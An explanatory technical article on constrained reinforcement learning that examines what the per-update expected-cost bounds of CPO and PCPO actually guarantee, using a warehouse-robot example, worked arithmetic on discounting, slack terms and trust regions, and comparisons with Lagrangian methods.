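# What expected-cost guarantees in trust-region reinforcement learning do not promise about safety

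## What is constrained reinforcement learning, and what does its cost budget limit?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measured harm, averaged over many attempts, within a budget. Part of its appeal is that some of its algorithms come with theorems about that average. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a well-known example. Its algorithm, CPO, improves a neural network in small steps, and the theorem bounds the average harm after each step.

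### Agents, policies and episodes

A robot that fetches boxes in a warehouse can serve as an example. Its control program is the agent. At each step, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation that includes the robot's position and speed and the locations of shelves and people. The agent then sends an action, here a command to the wheels. The warehouse enters a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task, perhaps one point for each box delivered. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end or a time limit.

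The policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes this rule. The policy uses probabilities because learning by trial and error requires variation. A robot that always takes the same action in a given state never finds out whether another would work better.

The same policy earns different total rewards in different episodes, so the usual aim is to maximize the expected total, which is an average weighted by probability. For the robot, this is the value its mean total would approach if it ran the same policy for a very large number of episodes. Most of the theory also uses a discount factor, γ (gamma), which is a number below 1. A reward that arrives t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. This keeps the total finite when there is no time limit, where an ordinary sum could grow forever.

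### Why cost gets a function of its own

Achiam and colleagues motivate CPO with the example of a robot arm learning to assemble a new product in a factory. If the arm is free to try anything, it may damage itself or the factory, or hurt nearby workers. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a suite of test environments, adds that such an arm might flail at random at first because it has learned nothing yet.

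A designer can discourage collisions by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the arm hits something. But no designer can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper on Safety Gym. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to accept collisions in exchange for reward, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. The range between the two can be narrow. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a region too small to hold the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

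In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer keeps a separate cost function, which measures how undesirable each step was, and sets a limit on the total. OpenAI's example is a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine until the car meets it, instead of fixing the fine and seeing how many collisions follow. Trips and collisions still trade off against each other, but the designer now specifies a collision rate, which an insurer or a regulator can debate, rather than a penalty weight such as 5, which means nothing to anyone outside the training run.

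Ray and colleagues give two more reasons for separating cost from reward. Safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost does not make the system meaningfully safer, and a limit expresses this naturally. They also conjecture that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do. For example, "do not strike a human" applies whatever a robot arm is building.

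Designers also want the limit to hold while the agent is still learning. This matters little in a simulator, where no one can be hurt. But Ray and colleagues expect training to move into the real world because complex systems, and especially human behaviour, are difficult to simulate. There, a robot arm could injure someone at any stage of training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment.

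The common alternative to CPO, the Lagrangian method, adds a weighted cost to the objective and adjusts the weight during training. Achiam and colleagues object that this guarantees constraint satisfaction only for the policy at convergence, not for the policies along the way. In their test with the four-legged robot, for example, the Lagrangian version stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. Its cost then spiked because the weight could not rise fast enough. CPO computes the weight from scratch at every update, which makes a guarantee for each update conceivable.

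### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model behind all of this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Write π for a policy, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and c₀, c₁, c₂ for the costs. E stands for the expectation over episodes that the policy could produce. Two numbers then summarize the policy:

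J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

The first is the expected discounted reward and the second the expected discounted cost. With d for the cost budget, the problem is:

**maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d**

A designer may add more cost functions, each with its own budget. Each constraint only compares a policy's average cost with the budget for that cost. A policy is feasible if it stays within every budget, and the best feasible policy is the one with the highest J.

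Routledge, which publishes Altman's book, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as minimizing delays and loss probabilities while maximizing throughput. Altman's model did not start out as a theory of accidents, and for quantities like delay, the average is often exactly what an operator cares about. Altman also proved that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy applies the same rule at every step, though that rule may have to randomize. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a deterministic policy might break a constraint that a mix of strategies would meet exactly. A policy may therefore meet its budget exactly by mixing careful and careless behaviour in the right proportion, which is acceptable by the model's standard.

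The expected-cost constraint is popular partly because it is convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. When both use the same discount factor, the expected total of reward plus weighted cost equals the expected reward plus the weighted expected cost, so methods built for rewards work almost unchanged for costs. This equality does not generally hold for worst cases. CPO uses an expected-cost constraint. Other formulations include chance constraints, which limit the probability of a bad event, and almost-sure constraints, which must hold with probability 1.

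### A warehouse robot with a budget of 25

For example, the warehouse robot's episodes might last 1,000 steps each. Parts of the floor are danger zones, perhaps the aisles where people pick goods by hand. Each step in a danger zone has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. The budget is 25 per episode, so the robot may spend up to 2.5% of its steps in danger zones on average.

The warehouse is imaginary, but its numbers are standard in the field. In their Safety Gym experiments, where simulated robots cross a floor scattered with hazards, Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction, and a cost limit of 25. Seven years later, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the same time limit and budget for every task it evaluates. People choose the budget by hand, and the operators of another warehouse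 might set it to 250 or 0.

This budget is an undiscounted total. A step in a danger zone counts 1 whether it comes first or last. CPO's theorem, on the other hand, bounds the discounted sum J_C, in which later steps count for less. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in all their experiments. At that value a cost loses half its weight after about 138 steps, and a cost at the very end of a 1,000-step episode keeps less than 1% of it. Some arithmetic for the warehouse robot shows how far apart the two totals can lie:

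| When the robot is in a danger zone | Undiscounted cost | Discounted cost (γ = 0.995) |
|---|---|---|
| The first 25 steps | 25 | 23.6 |
| 25 steps spread evenly over the episode | 25 | about 5 |
| The last 25 steps | 25 | 0.18 |
| The last 595 steps | 595 | 24.9 |
| All 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 199 |

In the fourth row, a robot that drives into a danger zone after 405 steps and stays there until the episode ends would satisfy a discounted budget of 25, although the number of steps it spends in danger is almost 24 times that budget.

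A designer could respond by lowering the discounted budget, but no single conversion factor works for all policies, because the factor depends on when the harm happens. If the costs fall evenly over the episode, an undiscounted cost of 25 corresponds to a discounted cost of about 5. If the costs come late, the robot could spend its last 311 steps in a danger zone and still meet a discounted budget of 5.

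Because costs are never negative and no discount weight exceeds 1, the discounted total can never be larger than the undiscounted one. A robot that meets an undiscounted budget of 25 therefore also meets a discounted budget of 25, but a robot that meets the discounted budget may still exceed the undiscounted one.

How much the difference between discounted and undiscounted total cost matters depends on the task. In one of the CPO experiments, an episode lasts only 15 steps and the last step still counts for 93% of its undiscounted weight, so the two totals are nearly equal. In Safety Gym's navigation tasks, a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one, so the chances to incur cost probably recur throughout the episode and the two totals should rise and fall together. They are still different quantities, though, and papers routinely switch between them. Ray and colleagues state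 their constraint in undiscounted form. The implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested use discounted targets to train their value functions, the networks that predict future reward and cost, but the evaluation counts undiscounted costs. Applying the theorem to a benchmark score therefore requires converting between the two totals first.

### What the expectation averages over

Discounted or not, the constrained quantity is an expectation, and three sources of randomness feed into it.

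Episodes start in different states, and Achiam and colleagues write μ for the probability distribution over those starting states. For the warehouse robot, μ covers where the pallets stand, which box the first order is for and how many people are on the floor. Safety Gym draws a new layout at the start of every episode, and some layouts are presumably much harder to cross safely than others.

The policy's own choices vary too. In the CPO experiments, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve over possible actions and the agent draws its action from that curve, so two robots in identical situations may steer slightly differently. An operator can remove this variation after training by always using the central action, as Tetteh and Fleming do when they evaluate each finished policy. The result is then the expected cost of a slightly different policy from the one that training constrained.

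The environment is also random, and the formula denotes its transition probabilities by P. For example, a wheel may slip, or someone may step out from behind a shelf. No policy can remove this randomness, but a careful one can leave a margin for such events.

J_C(π) combines all three into one number. It depends on the policy, μ and P, so the same network would have a different expected cost in another building. No one can observe this number directly, so the algorithm estimates it from a batch of episodes. For the two simpler robots in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes.

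Averaging also means that the budget limits cost across episodes rather than within each one. In the 15-step CPO task, a robot gathers apples and must avoid bombs, each bomb costs 1, and the limit is 0.1. This limit allows an average of about one bomb every ten episodes. An episode with one bomb therefore costs ten times the limit, even though the policy can still satisfy the constraint. The warehouse budget is also an average, but this is less obvious because a single episode could actually contain 25 steps that count toward it. Tetteh and Fleming state that in their own tasks the constraint limits the expected cost to 25 and does not require every episode to stay within it.

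The budget d limits expected cost, which is an average over possible runs, but a warehouse manager has one robot in one building on a given day, with particular people in the aisles. Suppose someone has proved that the robot's policy satisfies J_C(π) ≤ d, or exceeds d by at most a stated amount. What can the manager infer from that bound about this robot?

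## What does a trust-region update guarantee about cost?

Each step in deriving the bound adds a condition, so what the warehouse manager can infer from it depends on those conditions.

In each round of training, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm uses that batch to choose a slightly different policy. To stay within the budget, the algorithm must estimate the new policy's expected cost before the agent runs it. Estimating one policy's cost from another policy's episodes is called off-policy evaluation and is known to be hard. Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to avoid this problem. CPO approximates the new policy's cost with data from the old one and keeps the two policies close together so that a theorem can bound the error.

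### The difference in cost between two policies

Call the old policy π and the new one π′. Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards if the robot follows π. Let Q(s, a) be the same quantity if the robot takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The cost advantage of the action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the robot's expected discounted cost at a junction is 3, but rises to 5 if it turns into the picking aisle now, the turn has a cost advantage of 2. Despite the name, a positive cost advantage is undesirable. The advantage in every state averages to zero over π's own actions.

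Suppose the robot follows π′ for an episode, and we add up the advantages of its actions, multiplying the one at step t by γ^t. On average, each advantage equals the cost of that step, plus γ times V of the next state, minus V of the current state. The V of each later state is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, leaving the episode's discounted cost minus V of its starting state. Averaged over episodes, this is J_C(π′) − J_C(π).

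The usual form of this result, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, collects the steps of an episode into a single average. It uses the discounted state distribution ρ_π, which is the share of discounted time that a policy π spends in each state:

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) [ P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + … ]

Here P(s_t = s) is the probability that the robot is in state s at step t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The identity is then:

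**J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A(s, a) ], with s drawn from ρ_π′ and a from π′**

It is exact, and it holds for any two policies, however different.

### Old states in place of new ones

The states come from ρ_π′, which is a problem because the algorithm needs them before the update. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024), a paper on a related algorithm for long-run average costs, notes that no trajectories of the new policy are available until the update has happened. The actions are easier to handle. Both networks output probabilities, so the algorithm can multiply each recorded advantage by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. A similar correction for the states would require a model of how the warehouse responds to the robot's actions, which the algorithm does not have.

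CPO therefore keeps the old states and changes only the actions. The result is a surrogate, an approximation that the algorithm can estimate from existing data:

L(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A(s, a) ], with s drawn from ρ_π and a from π′

When π′ equals π, the surrogate equals the true cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that their gradients are also equal there. The surrogate's error is therefore much smaller than the policy change itself when that change is small.

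It can matter for larger changes, as a toy version of the warehouse shows. Suppose the robot is always either on the open floor or in a picking aisle. It starts on the floor, each step in the aisle has a cost of 1, and γ is 0.9. Under the old policy, the robot moves from the floor into the aisle with probability 10% at each step, and once in the aisle it stays there with probability 50% at each step. The new policy raises these probabilities to 20% and 75%.

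The old policy's expected discounted cost is 1.41 and the new policy's is 3.56, but the surrogate estimate for the new policy is only 3.11. The surrogate includes the robot's worse behaviour in the aisle, where the new policy does the most harm per step, but not the extra time the robot spends there. The aisle's share of discounted time rises from 14% under the old policy to 36% under the new one.

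### How large the error can be

The true cost and the surrogate both average the expected advantage of the new policy's action in each state, but over different state distributions, ρ_π′ and ρ_π. If ε_C is the largest absolute value of that expected advantage in any state, the two averages differ by at most ε_C times the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between ρ_π′ and ρ_π.

The next step is to limit how far these distributions can drift apart. Total variation measures how much the two policies differ in one state:

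TV(s) = ½ × the sum over actions of |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|

In the toy warehouse, TV is 0.10 on the floor and 0.25 in the aisle. Achiam and colleagues prove that the summed difference between the two state distributions is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of TV(s) over the states that the *old* policy visits. When the policies differ at one step, the probabilities of the next states change by at most 2 × TV(s) in total. That change can persist through every later step, and the discount weights of those steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). The extra γ appears because an action affects the state only one step later.

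Together these facts give Corollary 2 of the CPO paper, which in this notation reads:

**J_C(π′) ≤ L(π′) + 2γ ε_C / (1 − γ)² × E[ TV(s) ], with s drawn from ρ_π**

The added term has (1 − γ)² in its denominator because adding up advantages over a whole episode contributes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) and the drift in states contributes the other. In the toy warehouse, this term is about 7.7, while the surrogate's actual error is about 0.5.

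Earlier bounds used the largest total variation divergence over all states, which no one can measure in a large environment. Corollary 2 uses an average over visited states, which the algorithm can estimate from its batch. This brought the theory much closer to the trust-region algorithms already in use.

### From total variation to KL divergence

Those algorithms limit KL divergence rather than total variation. In a single state, it is:

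KL(s) = the sum over actions of π′(a|s) × log[ π′(a|s) / π(a|s) ]

KL divergence is zero if the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and positive otherwise. Two standard inequalities connect it to Corollary 2. Pinsker's inequality states that TV(s) is at most √(KL(s)/2). By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. It follows that:

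E[ TV(s) ] ≤ √( ½ E[ KL(s) ] )

In the toy warehouse the left side is 0.12 and the right side 0.17, so the conversion makes the bound somewhat looser.

The trust region is the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most a chosen limit δ (delta). Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 in their experiments. The update in the toy warehouse has an average KL divergence of 0.057, so it would fall outside CPO's trust region at that setting.

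The trust region limits the average KL divergence over visited states, so it restricts the policy only weakly in states that the robot rarely reaches. If a state accounts for a thousandth of the discounted time and δ = 0.01, the KL divergence in that state could be as high as 10, and the new policy may behave completely differently there. The bound still holds because ε_C is a maximum over all states, including any that no recorded episode has reached. For the same reason, no batch of episodes can show for certain how large ε_C is.

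### The CPO update and its bound

Let π_k be the policy after k updates. To choose the next policy, CPO solves this problem, in which all states come from the discounted distribution of π_k and all actions from the candidate policy π:

- maximize the expected *reward* advantage of π over π_k,
- subject to L(π) ≤ d, so that the predicted cost is within the budget,
- and subject to E[ KL(s) ] ≤ δ, so that π lies in the trust region.

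Any solution has a predicted cost of at most d. Corollary 2 limits how far the true cost can exceed the prediction, and inside the trust region the average TV is at most √(δ/2). Substituting this gives Proposition 2:

**J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²**

The left side is the new policy's expected discounted cost. On the right, d is the cost budget, δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. Everything after d is the slack term. If a designer sets several cost functions, each has its own budget, ε_C and slack.

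Achiam and colleagues also describe an update without this slack. It requires the predicted cost plus a penalty for the distance between the old and new policies to stay within d. Since this sum is an upper bound on the true cost, every solution would meet the budget. However, the penalty becomes very steep when γ is close to 1, so the policy might hardly change from one update to the next. CPO replaces the penalty with a trust region, which allows larger steps but may let the true cost exceed d.

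The CPO paper is not entirely consistent about how closely its updates satisfy the constraint. Its abstract refers to "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which Proposition 2 supports, but its comparison with earlier work claims guaranteed constraint satisfaction throughout training, which only the penalized update would provide. *ProSh* (2025), which proposes a different kind of safeguard, objects that trust-region methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. The objection is correct if "safe" means within the budget.

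### PCPO's two steps

If the current policy exceeds the cost limit d by too much, no policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within d, and CPO's optimization problem has no solution. CPO then switches to a recovery step that lowers the cost without regard to the reward. Proposition 2 does not apply to that step.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this situation by splitting the update in two. The reward step maximizes the expected reward advantage within the trust region and ignores cost. The projection step then moves from the resulting intermediate policy to the closest policy whose predicted cost is within the budget, or changes nothing if the intermediate policy's predicted cost is already within it. Closeness can be measured by KL divergence or by the ordinary distance between the networks' parameters, but the worst-case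 bounds on cost, Theorems 3.1 and 3.2, cover only the KL version.

Theorem 3.1 applies if the current policy satisfies the budget. Its cost bound is identical to CPO's:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The proof relies on the set of policies within the budget being convex. The current policy lies in that set, so projecting the intermediate policy onto the set cannot take it further from the current one. The new policy is therefore still within δ of the current one, and CPO's argument still applies.

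If the current policy violates the budget, this reasoning fails, because the projection may have to travel some way to get back. Theorem 3.2 accounts for the journey. Let b⁺ be the amount by which the current policy's expected cost exceeds the budget, or zero if it does not. Then:

**J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √( 2(δ + (b⁺)² α_KL) ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²**

Yang and colleagues define α_KL as 1/(2gᵀH⁻¹g), where g is the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the network's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. α_KL is large if the policy has to change a lot to lower its cost a little. The product (b⁺)² α_KL is approximately the smallest KL divergence that brings the predicted cost back to the budget. If that divergence is three times δ, the slack doubles, provided ε_C stays the same. For large violations, the slack grows roughly in proportion to b⁺.

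Both proofs assume that the set of policies within the budget is closed and convex. They also assume that steps are small enough to treat KL divergence as symmetric, although it generally is not. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the real constraint set may not be convex, but argue that a linear approximation is accurate enough for small steps. The proof of Theorem 3.2 also approximates the distance back to the budget, assuming that the violation is small. The bound therefore becomes weaker and its derivation less reliable as b⁺ grows. The paper's main text omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the projection step's constraint, but the proof in the supplement includes it. The theorem depends on that factor, which is 200 when γ is 0.995.

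CPO and PCPO have the same worst-case bound for a policy within its budget. Yet in the two tasks with the simplest robot, Yang and colleagues report 66 times and 15 times less constraint violation for PCPO than for CPO at the same improvement in reward. They also observed that PCPO with ordinary distance, which lacks this bound, satisfied the constraints better than the KL version. The bound therefore seems to be a poor guide to which method will keep costs lower in practice.

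### What Lagrangian methods lack

Write ν (nu) for the weight that a Lagrangian method puts on cost. After each batch, the usual rule for adjusting it is:

ν_new = max( 0, ν + η (J_C(π_k) − d) )

Here η is a learning rate. The weight ν rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget. If training converges, the final policy must be within the budget, because otherwise ν would still be rising. This is why Achiam and colleagues say such methods have a guarantee at convergence. Until then, the policy responds to a weight based on past costs, and no inequality relates the next policy's cost to the budget d.

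A cautious designer could start with a very high weight. Achiam and colleagues tried this with their simplest robot, starting ν at 1,000. The robot satisfied the constraint, but the high starting weight could substantially reduce its reward. They also doubt that it would prevent spikes like the one in the four-legged robot's cost, because the weight may have fallen by the time the robot learns to run. Tuning the rate η involves a similar compromise, since a low rate makes the weight adjust too slowly and a high rate makes the agent overcautious.

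CPO introduced a bound for each update that also applies to neural network policies. This is a real advance for anyone who has to run the intermediate policies on physical equipment. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, call the lack of such a guarantee in Lagrangian methods hazardous for this reason. Their projection method, CUP, has a bound of the same form, the budget plus a slack term, and their underlying result on the difference between two policies includes CPO's as a special case. Tangri and Calliess (2026) still draw the same contrast between Lagrangian methods and CPO.

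The table compares the worst case for the next policy's expected discounted cost. "Slack" stands for √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

| Update | Current policy within budget | Current policy over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized update | at most d | at most d, if the problem has a solution |
| CPO | at most d + slack | at most d + slack, if the problem has a solution |
| PCPO with KL projection | at most d + slack | at most d + a larger slack that grows with the violation |
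| Lagrangian method | no bound for a single update | no bound for a single update |

Costs can be low even without a bound. A well-tuned Lagrangian method may stay close to its cost limit throughout, but its user has to measure the costs to know.

### The theorem as a contract

Proposition 2 applies to every update that solves CPO's problem, throughout training. It does not apply to the robot's initial, untrained policy or to CPO's recovery steps. Tangri and Calliess extend CPO to limit the probability of a high cost. Their algorithm has one ordinary update and two kinds of recovery, and they state explicitly that the worst-case bounds apply only to the ordinary update.

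The guarantee covers one specified cost function, whatever that function measures. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the agent controls the traffic lights in a grid of roads, and the constraint is that lights should stay red for at most 7 seconds at a time. The PCPO theorems apply there just as they apply to a robot avoiding hazards. But they limit only the cost of long red lights, so we could not infer anything about collisions at the junctions from a bound for that task.

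The guarantee also applies to only one environment, because the derivation compares two policies under the same starting distribution μ and transition probabilities P. If the warehouse's floor layout changes after the last batch of data is collected, the old measurements of cost and advantage no longer describe the robot's environment.

The guarantee limits the average discounted cost over episodes, and it depends on the discounting. For a robot that runs indefinitely, an operator may care more about the long-run average cost per step, and Agnihotri and colleagues show that CPO's bound does not carry over to that case. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the slack in the bound grows without limit, even after multiplication by 1 − γ to convert a discounted total into a cost per step. They had to derive a new bound that depends instead on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades.

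So the manager can conclude that, over very many episodes in this warehouse, the mean discounted value of this one cost would be at most d plus the slack. Even that conclusion rests on four assumptions:

1. The expectations are exact. The theorem uses the true cost of the current policy, the true advantages and the true average KL divergence, while a real algorithm estimates all of them from a finite batch. Tangri and Calliess note that neither their bounds nor CPO's include this estimation error.
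2. The update problem has a solution. Some policy that the network can represent must lie in the trust region and have a predicted cost within the budget.
3. The algorithm finds a policy that satisfies the constraints as stated, rather than those of a simplified problem. The code that people run solves an approximation.
4. Costs are bounded. If a single step could have an arbitrarily high cost, ε_C might be infinite and the bound would be empty.

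### Does the slack add up over many updates?

Training can involve thousands of updates, and a small overshoot at each could add up to a large one. CPO's bound rules this out as long as every update problem has a solution, because it limits how far each new policy's expected cost can exceed the budget, rather than how far it can exceed the previous policy's cost.

If the budget is 25 and every update has a slack of 5, the expected cost after one update could be as high as 30. The next policy must also have a *predicted* cost of at most 25, so its true cost is again at most 30, and the same limit holds after a thousand updates. In reality, the slack varies between updates because ε_C depends on the new policy, but only the latest update's slack affects the current limit.

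By contrast, CPO's guarantee for reward is relative to the previous policy's reward. Under Proposition 1 of the CPO paper, each update can lower expected reward by at most a similar amount, so a thousand updates could lose a thousand times that amount in the worst case.

The condition that every problem has a solution can fail when a policy is over budget. A policy within its budget always satisfies the condition, since the algorithm can leave the policy unchanged. But if a policy has a cost of 30 and the budget is 25, CPO must find another policy inside the trust region with a predicted cost at least 5 lower, and there may be none. An update can therefore comply with Proposition 2 and still leave the policy so far over budget that the next problem has no solution, in which case Proposition 2 does not cover the next update.

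PCPO's Theorem 3.2 covers this case, but its guarantee can weaken from one update to the next. The overshoot allowed at one update becomes the starting violation b⁺ of the next, which loosens the bound further. If ε_C and α_KL are large enough, the worst-case limits grow indefinitely. The projection is meant to reduce the actual costs, which need not grow with the limits, but the theorem alone does not rule out that they will.

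*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) presents a later method, C-TRPO, which changes the measure of distance between policies so that every trust region contains only policies within the budget. In this idealized form, no update exceeds the budget, and the next update's optimization problem always has a solution. The practical algorithm relies on estimates and approximations, however, so it can still produce an unsafe policy. According to *CSPO* (2026), C-TRPO then takes a recovery step much like CPO's, minimizing cost within an ordinary KL trust region.

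## How tight is the guarantee, and does the algorithm in use keep it?

Under Proposition 2, the expected discounted cost of the warehouse robot's next policy can exceed the budget d by at most the slack, √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)². At the settings researchers use, this slack can easily be larger than any cost the robot could incur. Measured costs have stayed far lower, but the code that produced them solves only an approximation of the problem in the proposition.

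### The slack in numbers

The designer chooses δ and γ. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) ran CPO with the same δ and γ = 0.99, which gives a slack of about 1,400 × ε_C.

A robot that incurs a cost of at most 1 per step has a discounted total cost of at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. It would reach that total by staying in a danger zone forever. Once ε_C exceeds 0.071, the slack alone is larger than 100, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The table repeats the calculation for other discount factors, always with δ = 0.01.

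| γ | Slack | Largest possible discounted cost | ε_C at which the slack reaches that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.7 × ε_C | 10 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 × ε_C | 100 | 0.071 |
| 0.995 | 5,629 × ε_C | 200 | 0.036 |
| 0.999 | about 141,000 × ε_C | 1,000 | 0.007 |

Achiam and colleagues report no values of ε_C, but a small change in policy can bring it to 0.1. At the junction in the earlier example, turning into the picking aisle had a cost advantage of 2. If the old policy almost never turned there and the new one turns one time in twenty, ε_C is about 0.1 or more. The slack is then at least 140 at γ = 0.99 and 563 at γ = 0.995, so the bound is vacuous in both cases.

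The toy warehouse has this problem even with a γ of only 0.9. For a policy whose true cost is 3.56, Corollary 2 gives an upper limit of 3.11 + 7.7, or about 10.8, although no policy in that warehouse can have a cost above 10.

Smaller steps would shrink the slack. With ε_C = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a slack of 1 requires δ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 20,000 times smaller than the usual setting. At γ = 0.995, it requires about 3 × 10⁻⁸. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because smaller steps would normally reduce ε_C too. If ε_C fell in proportion to √δ, a δ of 7 × 10⁻⁵ would be enough at γ = 0.99. But the theorem doesn't ensure that ε_C falls, because ε_C is a maximum over all states and δ limits only an average.

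Some of the looseness arises because the theorem allows for episodes that never end. Point-Gather, the CPO task with apples and bombs, has eight bombs, so an episode can cost at most 8. Yet at γ = 0.995 the slack stays below 8 only if ε_C is below 0.0014. Point-Gather episodes last 15 steps, and a bound derived for that length could replace the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 40,000, with at most 15², or 225. This would not help with 1,000-step episodes, where the square of the length is a million.

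### What an average limit on change permits

The trust region limits only the average KL divergence across states, so it barely restricts the policy in states that account for little of the discounted time. Suppose that in one state the old policy takes a certain action with probability one in a million, and the new policy takes it every time. The KL divergence in that state is log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. If the policy changes nowhere else, the average stays within a limit of 0.01 as long as the state's share of discounted time is no more than 0.01/13.8, or about 0.0007.

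A state with such a small share can still be visited often. At γ = 0.99, a single visit at the start of an episode has a weight of 0.01, so the robot could start 7% of its episodes in this state without exceeding the limit. Later visits weigh less, so a doorway that the robot crosses once in every episode, but never before step 262, also falls under the limit. The theorem's trust region would allow the robot to reverse its behaviour at that doorway in a single update.

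The same calculation works for the bell curves that CPO's policies use. With one action dimension and a fixed width, moving the curve's centre by k standard deviations produces a KL divergence of k²/2. A δ of 0.01 therefore lets the centre move by 0.14 standard deviations if the change is the same in all states. If the whole change falls on a state with a share of 0.0007, the centre can move by more than five standard deviations.

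With exact expectations, the cost constraint catches a harmful change of this kind. In the one-in-a-million example at γ = 0.99, the predicted cost rises by about 0.07 times the action's cost advantage. An action with an advantage of 2 adds 0.14, and one that permanently strands the robot in a danger zone could add about 7. If the policy is already at its cost budget, an update could include the change only if it lowered the predicted cost by as much elsewhere.

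A real algorithm has to estimate the predicted cost from a batch of actions chosen by the old policy. If the state makes up 0.07% of a batch of 30,000 steps, the batch contains about 22 visits to it. The old policy almost certainly took other actions on all of them, so the dangerous action contributes nothing to the estimate. The dangerous action would appear in about one batch in 46,000, and its probability ratio of a million would then make the estimate jump. The estimate is therefore correct on average over a very large number of batches but misses the harm in nearly all of them.

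The KL estimate is more reliable here because it directly compares the two networks' probabilities at each state in the batch, whether or not the action occurred. Neither estimate includes states the robot never reached.

Such a batch would not push the algorithm towards the dangerous action either, because the algorithm estimates reward from the same recorded actions. The change would have to be a side effect of what the network learned from other states, since the same parameters control its behaviour in every state. The example therefore describes what the limit permits, and only experiments can show how often such changes happen in neural networks.

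### From the theorem to the code

Solving CPO's update problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so the code solves a simpler one. Let x be the change in the network's parameters and e the amount by which the current policy's cost exceeds the budget, which is negative if there is room to spare. Let g_R and g_C be the gradients of the expected reward advantage and the predicted cost, with H defined as for PCPO. The simpler problem is:

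**maximize g_Rᵀx subject to e + g_Cᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ**

The predicted cost is now a linear function of the parameters, and the KL divergence is a quadratic one. Both approximations are good for small steps. With a single cost function, the solution has a closed formula, but it requires inverting H. This matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it would take too much computation. The code instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the required answer iteratively. Eckel and colleagues allowed 15 iterations.

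All the inputs are estimates too. If the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 25, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 4.6. With a budget of 25, a policy with a true expected cost of 29 could easily appear to satisfy the constraint.

The advantages are even harder to estimate. CPO uses a setting λ, between 0 and 1, and a higher λ makes each estimate rely more on the costs recorded later in the episode and less on a value network's predictions. Achiam and colleagues found that with λ = 1, the algorithm greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient for their more complex robots and took unsafe steps. They tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1, and settled on 0.5 for those robots. This choice clearly affected safety, but Proposition 2 assumes exact advantages, so it doesn't help with choosing λ.

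The solution to the simplified problem may violate the original constraints. CPO therefore finishes each update with a line search, which shortens the step until the predicted cost and the average KL divergence are acceptable. Its recovery step ends with the same kind of search. The search corrects errors from the linear and quadratic approximations, but it uses estimates from the same batch, so it cannot correct for an unrepresentative batch or for the surrogate's own error. There is no direct evidence of the new policy's true cost until the robot runs it.

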